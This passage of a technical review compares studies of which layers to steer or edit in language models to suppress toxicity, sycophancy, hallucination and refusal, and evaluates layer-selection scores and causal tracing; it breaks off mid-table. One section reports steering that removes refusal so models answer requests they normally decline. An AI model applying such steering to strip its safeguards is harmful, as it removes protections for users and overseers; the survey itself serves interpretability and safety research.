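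To find out which layers mattered, they switched the subtraction off in groups of four layers and checked whether toxicity came back. Layers 15 to 18 appeared to matter most, and the lowest layers contributed less. They don't name the model for this test, but it was probably Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The method can also reveal layers where the subtraction increases toxicity. Toxicity was higher with the subtraction switched off in the top 26 layers than in the top 28, so applying it at those two additional layers had made the model more toxic.

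Recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it are different steps, and they may happen at different depths. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) studied recognition and identified a small run of consecutive middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the analysis by comparing the cosine similarity of two normal requests with that of a normal and a malicious one. The two similarities were about the same in the lower layers. In every safety-trained model tested, a gap between them opened in the middle layers, widened quickly and then levelled off.

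*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) had already shown that simple classifiers can separate malicious from normal inputs in early layers, so the researchers went too far in concluding that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content. A classifier can detect a difference confined to a few directions, which cosine similarity can miss because it compares whole vectors. The "safety layers" are better described as the layers where the difference becomes large. Some of the difference may also reflect style, because the malicious requests came from jailbreak attacks and the normal ones from a general set of instructions.

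Probes find a similar range of depths. The forum post *why residual streams are the wrong place to probe for safety* reports the clearest safety signal at 44 to 69 per cent of depth in the models it lists, usually in the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream. The post offers no evidence that intervening on those layers changes behaviour.

For refusal, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, moved weights between models. They took two models, each with a safety-trained counterpart of the same architecture, and copied parts of the safety-trained version into the other. This adds refusal; it does not suppress anything. Copying all the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying all the attention weights, so refusal seems to depend on different components from sycophancy. They then copied MLP weights in blocks of four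 layers, each time adding the block that helped most. Layers 9 to 12 came first in all six searches. (Zong and colleagues count from 0 and call them 8 to 11.)

The six-out-of-six result rests on small counts. In two of the searches, the winning block tied with others on refusals and was chosen by a secondary criterion. In the other four, it beat the runner-up by one refusal out of 30 prompts. On a larger set of 100 prompts, used for only one of the model pairs, the same block won by 13 refusals to 11. In that test, copying the first half of the network, which contains layers 9 to 12, produced 24 refusals, while copying the second half produced 44.

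The order of the later blocks also changed with the set of prompts. This kind of instability is easy to overlook. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) points out that earlier work used several data samples to find safety-critical parameters but didn't check whether the results agreed.

### The locations side by side

The table below also includes *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), which looked at three kinds of failure in medical question answering. Layer numbers start at 1 where a study makes its numbering clear. Where it doesn't, the relative depth could be off by 0.03 or 0.04. "Causal" means that researchers changed the network at different layers and compared the effects on behaviour.

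| Behaviour | Model | Layer | Total layers | Relative depth | Intervention | How the layer was chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious persona, sycophancy, hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 28 | 0.57 | Vector added | Convention: no search reported | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Malicious persona, sycophancy, hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 32 | 0.50 | Vector added | Causal: best in earlier steering tests | Heyman and Vandeputte |
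| Malicious persona, sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 28 | 0.71 | Vector added | Causal: best in earlier steering tests | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 28 | 0.57 | Vector added | Causal: best in earlier steering tests | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Sycophancy towards other agents | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 14–18 | 32 | 0.44–0.56 | Activations patched to suppress it | Causal: patching layer by layer | *Not Just RLHF* |
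| Sycophancy towards the user | Llama-3.1-8B | 16–19 | 32 | 0.50–0.59 | None | Logit lens | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Sycophancy towards the user | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 1.00 | Activations patched both ways | Largest difference between runs | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Sycophancy towards the user | Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 28 | 0.96 | Activations patched both ways | Largest difference between runs | Wang, Li and colleagues |
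| Sycophancy towards the user | Every model in the study | 20 | Varies | Varies | Vector added or subtracted | Convention | *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* |
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o | Middle | Not public | About 0.5 | SAE feature added or subtracted | Only layer with an SAE | Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues |
| Toxicity | Probably Llama-2-7B | 15–18 | 32 | 0.47–0.56 | Vector subtracted | Causal: groups of layers left out | Yi and colleagues |
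| Harmfulness recognition | Several | Varies | Varies | 0.44–0.69 | None | Probes | *why residual streams are the wrong place to probe for safety* |
| Refusal | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9–12 | 28 | 0.32–0.43 | MLP weights copied in to add it | Causal: block by block | Zong and colleagues |
| Refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 9–12 | 32 | 0.28–0.38 | MLP weights copied in to add it | Causal: block by block | Zong and colleagues |
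| Medical: knowledge deficit, broken reasoning, overthinking | Llama-3.1-8B | 17, 15, 17 | 32 | 0.53, 0.47, 0.53 | Steering failed | Probes | Liu |
| Medical: knowledge deficit, broken reasoning, overthinking | Qwen2.5-7B | 24, 9, 5 | 28 | 0.86, 0.32, 0.18 | Steering failed | Probes | Liu |

Layer-by-layer tests of suppression have pointed to a particular region for only two of the behaviours listed, toxicity and sycophancy towards other agents. In both cases, the region is roughly layers 14 to 18 of 32. Of the three persona traits, hallucination has the weakest evidence, which comes only from steering that made models hallucinate more.

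### Why the middle layers recur

The usual explanation, drawn from Lad and colleagues' stages, is that early layers are still processing the wording and late layers are already selecting output tokens. In between, the model represents things like "this request is harmful" or "the user wants agreement" in a form that many later layers can use.

Some of the evidence above fits well with the idea that behaviours are found in the middle layers. The jury's influence enters at layers 14 to 18, and the effect of a trait instruction levels off at similar depths. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues studied models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that the layers between 20 and 80 per cent of depth stayed stable, while the final layers were highly sensitive to fine-tuning. However, that band contains 60 per cent of the layers, so knowing that a behaviour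 is in the middle may not narrow the choice much.

The explanation also fits adding a behaviour better than removing one. In the jury experiment, patching restored the original answer at every layer tested from 18 onwards, so late intervention can work if it replaces the whole residual stream. Subtracting a single direction that late is weaker because it leaves any copies in other directions in place, as in the toy model.

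The evidence for middle layers probably looks stronger than it is, because researchers often choose them by convention. Heyman and Vandeputte list the layers they used for 26 formatting and language instructions in four models, which they took from earlier steering research. For ten of the 26, the layer is exactly halfway through the network in all four models (16 of 32, 13 of 26, 16 of 32 and 21 of 42). A search across all layers would be unlikely to pick the exact midpoint that often, so many of these values are probably defaults. A count of such papers will favour the middle layers partly because those were the layers people tried. The same goes for the GPT-4o result. The table also draws heavily on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

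### Where the pattern breaks

The layers for the other instructions in that list are more scattered. The layer for writing in capital letters is 27 of 32 in Phi-3-mini and 29 of 32 in Mistral-7B. This makes sense if late layers handle the choice of tokens, since capitalisation is a property of tokens. But in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the layer for bullet lists is 9 and the layer for highlighted sections is 39. Both instructions concern formatting, and the usual explanation does not account for the gap between them.

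Further training may also move the best layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a simple task such as forming a plural. Patching worked best at layers 12 to 18 in a base Llama model, but at layers 24 to 32 in an instruction-tuned one. These tasks are not unwanted behaviours, but the difference is a reason to repeat the layer search when moving from a base model to its chat version.

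Liu's medical study is the clearest exception. Liu sorted wrong answers into three types. In a *knowledge deficit*, the model gets a fact wrong. In a *reasoning chain break*, the facts are right but the logic fails. In *overthinking*, the model answers the question correctly in at least 60 per cent of attempts but goes wrong in a long chain of reasoning. For each type, Liu trained probes at every layer to tell those responses from correct ones. In Llama-3.1-8B the probes performed best at layers 17, 15 and 17 respectively, where the usual account would put them, but in Qwen2.5-7B they performed best at layers 24, 9 and 5.

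Unreliable labels can't fully explain why the peaks differ between the models. Two clinical students agreed only moderately when they sorted failures into the three types (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they disagreed mainly about whether a failure was one of knowledge or of reasoning. Agreement on overthinking was 94 per cent, yet its peak moved furthest between the models, from a relative depth of 0.53 to 0.18.

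Flat accuracy curves are a more plausible cause, because when a probe does almost equally well at many layers, small differences decide where the peak falls. In Qwen, a single classifier for all three types did best at layer 18, fairly near the middle, but its accuracy was only 46.9 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. The two models may also represent these failures differently. The directions for the three types were much more alike in Llama (average cosine similarity of 0.82) than in Qwen (0.34).

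None of these peaks has yet proved a useful place to intervene. Liu tried 29 forms of steering on Llama with 1,273 questions, and none reliably corrected the failures. The code was probably not at fault, because steering refusal worked in a separate test. Steering along the direction shared by all three failure types reduced accuracy by 12.1 points, which suggests that the model also needs this direction to answer correctly. In Qwen, nine settings covering layers 5 to 18 changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points, but the peak at layer 24 remains untested. A sweep of only the middle third of Qwen, layers 10 to 18, would have missed all three peaks.

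## Shortlisting layers from recorded activations

A full sweep of 32 layers at five strengths on 100 prompts requires generating 16,000 responses and having a judge score them all. But anyone who has computed steering vectors has already recorded activations at every layer, since a single run of the model over a text passes through all of them. Several methods rank the layers from these recordings alone. Researchers have tested these methods mostly by strengthening behaviours, so their value for suppression is largely inferred.

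### Separation along the steering vector

If projecting a layer's activations onto its steering vector clearly separates examples with a behaviour from examples without it, the layer probably represents the behaviour in a way that the vector captures.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, turn this into a pass mark. They sort prompts by whether the model naturally shows the behaviour, compute the vector at each layer, and use it as a classifier on the same prompts. They then intervene at every layer where the classifier's F1 score exceeds 0.7, with

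$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the examples correctly labelled as showing the behaviour, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. The number of layers therefore varies with the model and the behaviour.

The threshold of 0.7 is only slightly above what a classifier can score without telling the examples apart. If half of the examples show the behaviour, labelling every example as showing it scores 0.67. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, steering got worse once the threshold passed about 0.8, which Vogels and colleagues explain by too few interventions remaining. We can't tell from this whether the layers that pass at 0.7 are better than an equal number of other layers.

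One of their open-ended tests did involve suppressing a behaviour, refusal, so that models would answer requests they would normally turn down. Averaged over six models, the method corrected 86 per cent of the responses that needed changing, compared with 84 per cent for ordinary steering at a fixed strength. The method also adjusts its strength at every token, so this small gain is the combined effect of the layer filter and the adaptive strength.

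A finer measure is the *discriminability index*, $d'$, which gives each layer a score instead of a pass or fail. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the line through the two group averages and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu^\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the averages and variances of the two groups along that line. As Hundia and colleagues point out, this takes no further runs of the model.

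Noise can inflate $d'$. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a difference of averages will partly separate two groups that differ only by chance. For pure noise with $k$ independent coordinates of equal variance and $n$ examples per group, $d'$ is roughly $\sqrt{2k/n}$ on the examples that produced the vector. With $k = 4{,}096$ and $n = 100$, that is about 9. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes the inflation smaller, but it may differ between layers. Building the vector on half of the examples and scoring it on the other half avoids the problem for both $d'$ and the F1 score.

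Most of the evidence for $d'$ compares datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that across 36 datasets, a higher $d'$ was associated with larger average effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way. This helps predict whether a behaviour can be steered at all, but doesn't address which layer to steer. In *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues found that $d'$ reliably identified the best layer on five multiple-choice datasets, all with one model, Gemma-2-9B-IT.

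Dividing by the spread is an important part of $d'$. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the raw size of the activation difference and how strongly steering brought out the behaviour. Raw size would be even less reliable for ranking layers, because activation vectors are much longer at some depths than at others.

### LayerNavigator and TopoSteer

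Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add a second consideration. Two groups may be well separated on average even though the individual examples differ in all sorts of directions, in which case a single vector may suit few of them. LayerNavigator works with matched pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. It first standardises each coordinate, subtracting its average over all examples and dividing by its standard deviation. With $\delta_l^i$ the difference between the two members of pair $i$ at layer $l$, the score is

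$$S_l = D_l + C_l, \qquad D_l = \frac{B_l}{B_l + W_l}, \qquad C_l = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \cos(\delta_l^i, v_l).$$

$B_l$ is the scatter between the two groups along the steering vector and $W_l$ is the scatter within them, so $D_l$ measures separation. $C_l$ measures consistency and is 1 if every pair differs in exactly the direction of the vector.

The first term is nearly the same thing as $d'$. If the groups are equally large and both measures use the same standardised activations and the same direction, a little algebra gives

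$$D_l = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4},$$

which rises whenever $d'$ does. Ranking layers by $D_l$ alone is then the same as ranking them by $d'$, and this will be useful below, because one large comparison includes $D_l$ as a method of its own.

This invented example has four pairs, two layers and two coordinates. Each cell lists the standardised activation with the behaviour, then without it.

| Pair | Layer A: activations | Layer A: difference | Layer B: activations | Layer B: difference |
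|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 1.4), (−0.2, 0.2) | (1.6, 1.2) | (1.4, 1.4), (−1.4, −0.2) | (2.8, 1.6) |
| 2 | (1.4, 0.2), (−0.2, 1.4) | (1.6, −1.2) | (1.4, −1.4), (−1.4, 0.2) | (2.8, −1.6) |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.2), (−1.4, −1.4) | (1.6, 1.2) | (−0.2, 1.4), (0.2, −0.2) | (−0.4, 1.6) |
| 4 | (0.2, −1.4), (−1.4, −0.2) | (1.6, −1.2) | (−0.2, −1.4), (0.2, 0.2) | (−0.4, −1.6) |

The average difference is (1.6, 0) at layer A and (1.2, 0) at layer B, so both steering vectors lie along the first coordinate. At layer A, the group averages on that coordinate are 0.8 and −0.8. The total variance is 1, of which $0.8^2 = 0.64$ lies between the groups, so $D = 0.64$. Every difference has length 2 and a first coordinate of 1.6, so every cosine is 0.8 and $C = 0.8$. At layer B, the group averages are 0.6 and −0.6, so $D = 0.36$. The cosines are 0.87 for the first two pairs and −0.24 for the last two, so $C =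 0.31$. LayerNavigator's scores are therefore 1.44 for layer A and 0.67 for layer B, so it selects layer A.

TopoSteer, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, scores the same differences in another way. It treats each $\delta_l^i$ as a point and joins all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines, known as a *minimum spanning tree*. The score is the total length of that network:

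$$s_l = \sum_{e \in \mathrm{MST}(\Delta_l)} w(e),$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the set of differences and $w(e)$ the length of line $e$. At layer A the four differences occupy only two points, 2.4 apart, so the score is 2.4. At layer B they form a square with sides of 3.2, and three sides are enough to connect the corners, so the score is 9.6. TopoSteer chooses layer B.

The reversal isn't a quirk of these numbers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the group averages stay fixed while the variation between examples grows by a factor $\sigma$, the tree's length grows by the same factor, whereas separation falls:

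$$s_l(\sigma) = \sigma\, s_l(1), \qquad D_l(\sigma) = \frac{B_l}{B_l + \sigma^2 W_l}.$$

The proof shows that the two scores can disagree, but not why the layer with the longer tree should be better to steer. The example gives some reason to doubt that it is, since layer B's steering vector points the wrong way for half of the pairs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that mean-difference steering averages the pairs' individual differences, that $D_l$ ignores them, and that $C_l$ uses their directions but not their lengths. These points are true and support measuring the spread, but a wide spread could just as well be a reason to avoid a layer.

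A layer's score can also fall because its groups are further apart, since standardising divides each coordinate by its total variation, which includes the gap between the groups. In addition, a long tree can come from one long line between two clusters. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the steering vector then points into the empty space between the clusters and represents neither. They recommend checking the longest line's share of the total length. In their data the differences always formed two clusters, because the questions had yes-or-no answers and the behaviour matched "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest.

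A variant of the score rescales every difference to length 1 before building the tree, so that only directions count. In tests, it often selected quite different layers from the standard score.

### Do the selectors beat random layers?

Nguyen and colleagues compared these selectors on five instruction-tuned models and six traits, including conscientiousness, self-awareness and a wish to build alliances. For each trait they used about 700 pairs to compute vectors and scores, and 100 other questions to measure the average probability of the answer that matched the trait. Every experiment strengthened the trait. Their random baseline drew layers from the middle third of the network, so it amounts to following the usual advice to choose middle layers, with no other criterion.

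With one layer, the averages over the six traits were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Unsteered | Random middle layer | $D_l$ only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
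| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

On Llama-8B, steering at a random middle layer gained 2.4 points over no steering, and TopoSteer gained a further 3.4. On the two largest Qwen models, the choice of selector made almost no difference. Across all five models, the average advantage over a random layer was 1.1 points for LayerNavigator, 1.4 for TopoSteer and 2.6 for the unit-length variant, most of which came from Qwen-3B. The random-layer figures are uncertain because they rest on a single draw for each trait. On Llama-8B, the layer drawn for the alliance trait beat every selector's choice.

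Choosing layers by separation alone did badly. Nguyen and colleagues also steered two and three layers at once, for 15 comparisons in total, and the layers chosen by $D_l$ did worse than random layers in ten of them. Since $D_l$ and $d'$ should rank layers in nearly the same order, this is a reason not to rely on $d'$, despite its success with Gemma-2-9B-IT. LayerNavigator, which uses consistency as well as separation, did better than random layers in 13 of the 15.

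Neither LayerNavigator nor TopoSteer is clearly better. TopoSteer's unit-length variant did better than LayerNavigator in ten comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. Its standard score, the one the theory describes, did better in seven and worse in seven. Nguyen and colleagues also searched through many related scores, distance measures and numbers of layers. The best combination matched or beat LayerNavigator for 29 of 30 pairs of model and trait, by 4.0 points on average. But they picked each combination after seeing the results, and none was best for every pair, so the search shows that better layers exist without showing how to find them.

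The most striking result came from steering three layers of Qwen-3B for conscientiousness. LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 (counting from 0), and the average probability of a conscientious answer fell to 51.6 per cent, from 69.4 per cent without steering. Random layers gave 69.0 per cent. The unit-length variant selected the network's last three layers, 33 to 35, and reached 84.9 per cent. The standard TopoSteer score selected the same layers as LayerNavigator and gave the same result.

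With one layer to choose, the unit-length variant picked layer 35 of Qwen-3B, the last layer, for all six traits. Always using the last layer would have done exactly as well, so the result doesn't show that the selector found the right place for a particular trait. The measurement may also explain some of the gain. Only the output step follows the last layer, so a vector added there shifts the scores of "yes" and "no" in nearly the same way on every question. Since the matching answer is "yes" about as often as "no", such a shift can raise the average mainly by correcting a general lean towards one answer. That would improve the test score without making the model's free text any more conscientious.

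Side effects further weaken the case for the selectors on Qwen-32B, the largest model. With three layers steered, TopoSteer beat random layers by about one point, but its average perplexity was 7.9, compared with 4.2 for random layers and 3.7 without steering. LayerNavigator had a perplexity of 7.4 and did slightly worse than random layers on the traits. A limit on perplexity could easily make random layers the better choice. On the two Llama models, perplexity barely changed under any selector. All of these runs added the full steering vector at strength 1 instead of tuning the strength for each layer.

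### Recording again after the first change

These scores describe the unaltered model. Adding a vector at one layer may make the vectors and scores for later layers out of date. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried choosing layers one at a time. They picked the best layer, added its vector, ran all the pairs through the steered model and recorded the activations. They then computed new vectors and scores from those recordings and chose the next layer. Choosing three layers this way requires recording activations for all the pairs three times.

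The sequential procedure seldom helped. Each selector has ten comparisons, from five models with two or three layers. The procedure made TopoSteer worse in eight of them and its unit-length variant worse in nine, while it improved LayerNavigator in six. Most changes were smaller than one point, though the unit-length variant lost 4.3 points on Llama-3B with three layers. The procedure may have helped so little because the first intervention moves both members of a pair in much the same way, so the differences between them hardly change.

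When the sequential procedure was used on three layers of Qwen-7B, randomly chosen layers gave the best result, 86.8 per cent, compared with 86.3 for LayerNavigator and 85.7 for TopoSteer.

### Using the model's own output step

Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile (LAP) needs no comparison of two groups to rank layers. It reads an answer off each layer with the logit lens. For prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct next tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the main quantity is the share of prompts for which the correct token already comes out on top:

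$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(l) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\right],$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into token scores and $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling that comes before it. Billa recommends steering at the layer where this is highest.

The reasoning is that a vector added to the stream stays there until the output step. If later layers don't interfere much, applying the output step directly to the vector shows roughly how it will affect the answer. For example, a vector that the output step turns into a high score for "Paris" would then make "Paris" more likely. LAP therefore assumes that the concept is already in the form in which the model will express it.

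Billa tested this on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, with five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word forms, and analogies. For each kind, Billa computed a difference of averages towards one answer, added it at each layer in turn, and recorded how much more likely that answer became. The rank correlation across layers between $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and this effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 for the five kinds of prompt, and was 0.78 for all of them pooled.

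Depth accounts for much of that correlation. In all five cases $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, and steering also worked better in later layers. Anything that grows with depth would therefore correlate with the steering effect. When Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation fell to 0.51. (The uncontrolled figure is a rank correlation and the controlled one is linear, so not all of the drop is due to depth.) With the same control, the correlation for geography alone was 0.37 and no longer significant.

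LAP chose a good single layer in four of five cases. For arithmetic, sequences, word forms and analogies, the layer it recommended had at least 99.7 per cent of the best layer's effect. For geography, it chose layer 25 when the best was layer 22, and got 0.1 per cent of the possible effect. Three of the four successes were at layer 24, so always using the second-to-last layer would have worked equally well for those three. But LAP's choice was better than the middle layer on sequences, where steering at layer 24 had a large effect with little disturbance to unrelated prompts, and steering at layer 13 had no useful effect.

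Trained classifiers were much less useful for choosing layers in the same experiments. A linear probe classified the prompts with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every one of the 26 layers, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. A threshold like the one in *In-Distribution Steering* would probably select all 26. Adding a learned correction to the logit lens (the "tuned lens") didn't help either. It identified the best layer for geography but not for the other four, and steering at the layer it chose for arithmetic made the intended answer slightly less likely.

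LAP seems better at predicting which concepts can be steered at all. Across 24 families of prompts with two possible answers, the highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Part of this correlation is expected, because steering doesn't work for concepts that the output step can't read at any layer. Among the remaining concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. There were also exceptions, such as odd and even numbers, where $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ reached 0.27 but steering did nothing because the vector didn't point towards the token "odd".

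LAP is hard to use for suppressing behaviours mainly because it needs a single correct next token, and no single token represents flattering the user or inventing a source. Billa suggests using the first token of the answer, adding up the probabilities of several tokens, or repeating the measurement at each step of the response, but has not tested these systematically. The way LAP is defined also makes it favour late layers, where subtracting a single vector may miss copies of the behaviour encoded in other directions.

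### What a shortlist is worth

If random layers do nearly as well, most of the saving comes from testing fewer layers, and the score contributes little. Testing six layers instead of 32 cuts the 16,000 responses to 3,000, however the six are chosen. Choosing them at evenly spaced depths is a strong alternative, because good layers tend to be neighbours. In a 32-layer model, layers 3, 8, 13, 19, 24 and 29 include at least one member of any run of six adjacent layers. A score is worth using if its six layers include a better one than the evenly spaced six do, but nobody seems to have made that comparison so far. In the tests above, each selector picked only one to three layers, and none were tried out before the final choice, which is a harder task than drawing up a shortlist.

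$d'$, LayerNavigator's score and TopoSteer's score each rank layers the same way for adding a behaviour and for suppressing it. Swapping the examples with the behaviour and those without it only reverses the sign of the steering vector and of each individual difference, which doesn't change $d'$, either of LayerNavigator's terms or the length of TopoSteer's tree. If the best layers for adding and suppressing differ, as the best places within blocks did for some traits in *Steering at the Source*, no score of this kind can identify the best layers for both.

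The rankings can also be sensitive to the wording of the example prompts. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) altered the prompts with synonyms and misspellings that kept their meaning, and LayerNavigator's top layer moved by as many as 17 positions. Selectors trained on measured steering effects did better than TopoSteer in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues (81.3 against 78.9 per cent on average), but they require interventions at every candidate layer.

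A sensible shortlist would combine a few evenly spaced layers with the top choices of two scores that tend to rank layers differently, such as LayerNavigator and the unit-length variant of TopoSteer. On Qwen-3B, this shortlist would have included both middle and final layers, and a small test could then have shown which of them to avoid. The scores take almost no compute once the activations have been recorded, so they are worth computing, but a bad score is little reason to rule out a layer.

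## Whether the layer that reveals a behaviour is the layer to change

In tests on facts, toxicity and emotions, the layer that revealed the most was often not the best one to change. Shortlisting scores detect information but don't test whether the model uses it. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, does test this, and two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, roughly follow the rule of changing the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect.

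### How causal tracing works

Researchers have used causal tracing mainly to find where a model holds facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". It takes three kinds of run:

1. The model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all the activations and notes the probability of "Seattle", here 0.923.
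2. The researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and runs the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but, at one token and one layer, puts back the activation saved from the first run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

Repeating step 3 for every token $t$ and layer $l$ gives a map of the network. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

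$$T_{t,l} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}(t,l) - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.40, its effect would be 0.43. In their main experiments, Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and used the largest effect over all tokens as the middle layer's score.

A large effect shows that an activation carries enough information to restore the answer. For suppression, it matters more whether the model would lose the answer without that activation. A large effect doesn't show this, since other activations may carry the same information.

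### Overwriting facts

ROME replaces a fact by altering the output matrix of a single MLP. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing effects were largest on average in the early layers. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for individual facts. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and for many of them the tracing effect peaked well away from the usual editing layers, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

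They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}.$$

Edits at a layer generally did not score higher when the tracing effect there was larger, as they should if editing works best where the model stores the fact. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the edits, which layer was edited explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

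Much of that 94.7 per cent probably comes from a single layer. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The ROME result alone would therefore be weak evidence, but Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other goals. Layer identity then explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

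The goal closest to suppression was fact erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer. Here tracing added no more than 0.3 points of explained variance with any of the four methods. It added the most in "fact forcing", where the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's vectors, the same input that tracing uses. With fine-tuning, tracing raised the explained variance from 69.7 to 72.4 per cent for edits to one layer, and from 63.4 to 66.6 per cent for edits to five. The relationship was statistically clear, but ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

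The main result also held in GPT2-XL, on a second dataset, and with facts located by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. But these experiments all used short factual statements, and the result may not hold for a behaviour like flattery.

### Toxicity in GPT2-XL

Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, applied tracing to a behaviour they wanted to suppress, the generation of toxic text. They collected about 1,300 prompts that look fairly harmless but tend to draw toxic text from GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. They added noise to the most toxic phrase in each prompt, then measured which activations restored the first token of the toxic continuation. The first six layers had the largest average effects.

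This is much earlier than layers 15 to 18, the region Yi and colleagues found, probably in Llama-2-7B. The models differ, but the method may also explain some of the gap. Tracing damages particular words in the prompt, so it may favour the layers that first process those words.

Das and colleagues then edited MLP weights with a version of MEMIT, which works like ROME but spreads the change over several layers. These are the results when they trained the model to give a stock refusal:

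| Layers edited | Perplexity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 62.9% |
| One random layer (average of five runs) | 88.1 | 47.5% |
| One layer chosen by tracing | 88.6 | 56.2% |
| Several random layers | 106.1 | 28.6% |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 133.0 | 37.4% |
| Several layers chosen by tracing | 105.6 | 53.4% |

Editing random layers suppressed far more toxicity than editing traced ones, at almost the same perplexity, whether the edit covered one layer or several. The single-layer comparison is probably more reliable, because it averages five random choices, while the figure for several random layers appears to come from only one choice.

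However, perplexity doesn't capture all the damage. Das and colleagues saw degenerate text after random edits, and an automatic judge rated the text as more coherent after edits to traced layers. Some of the apparent detoxification may therefore be due to the model no longer writing properly. Das and colleagues also tested the edits only on the prompts they had edited.

Tracing looked more useful when the edit directly lowered the probability of the toxic token, without teaching a replacement. On about 100 prompts, this deletion at traced layers left 22.3 per cent of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102.4. At random layers among the first 15, it left 19.4 per cent toxic, with a perplexity of 125.9 and slightly lower coherence. If the limit on perplexity were 110, for example, only the traced layers would qualify.

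### Probe peaks and steering peaks

Probes raise the same problem in a different form. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied three models that accept text, audio and images. They added emotions to the models' responses, so this is evidence about strengthening. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers (numbered from 0), probes trained on audio or images and tested on text did best at layer 27, the last one. The researchers then added a direction for joy at different layers. At each layer, the push was 12 per cent as long as the activation. A separate classifier scored responses to 30 prompts:

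| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
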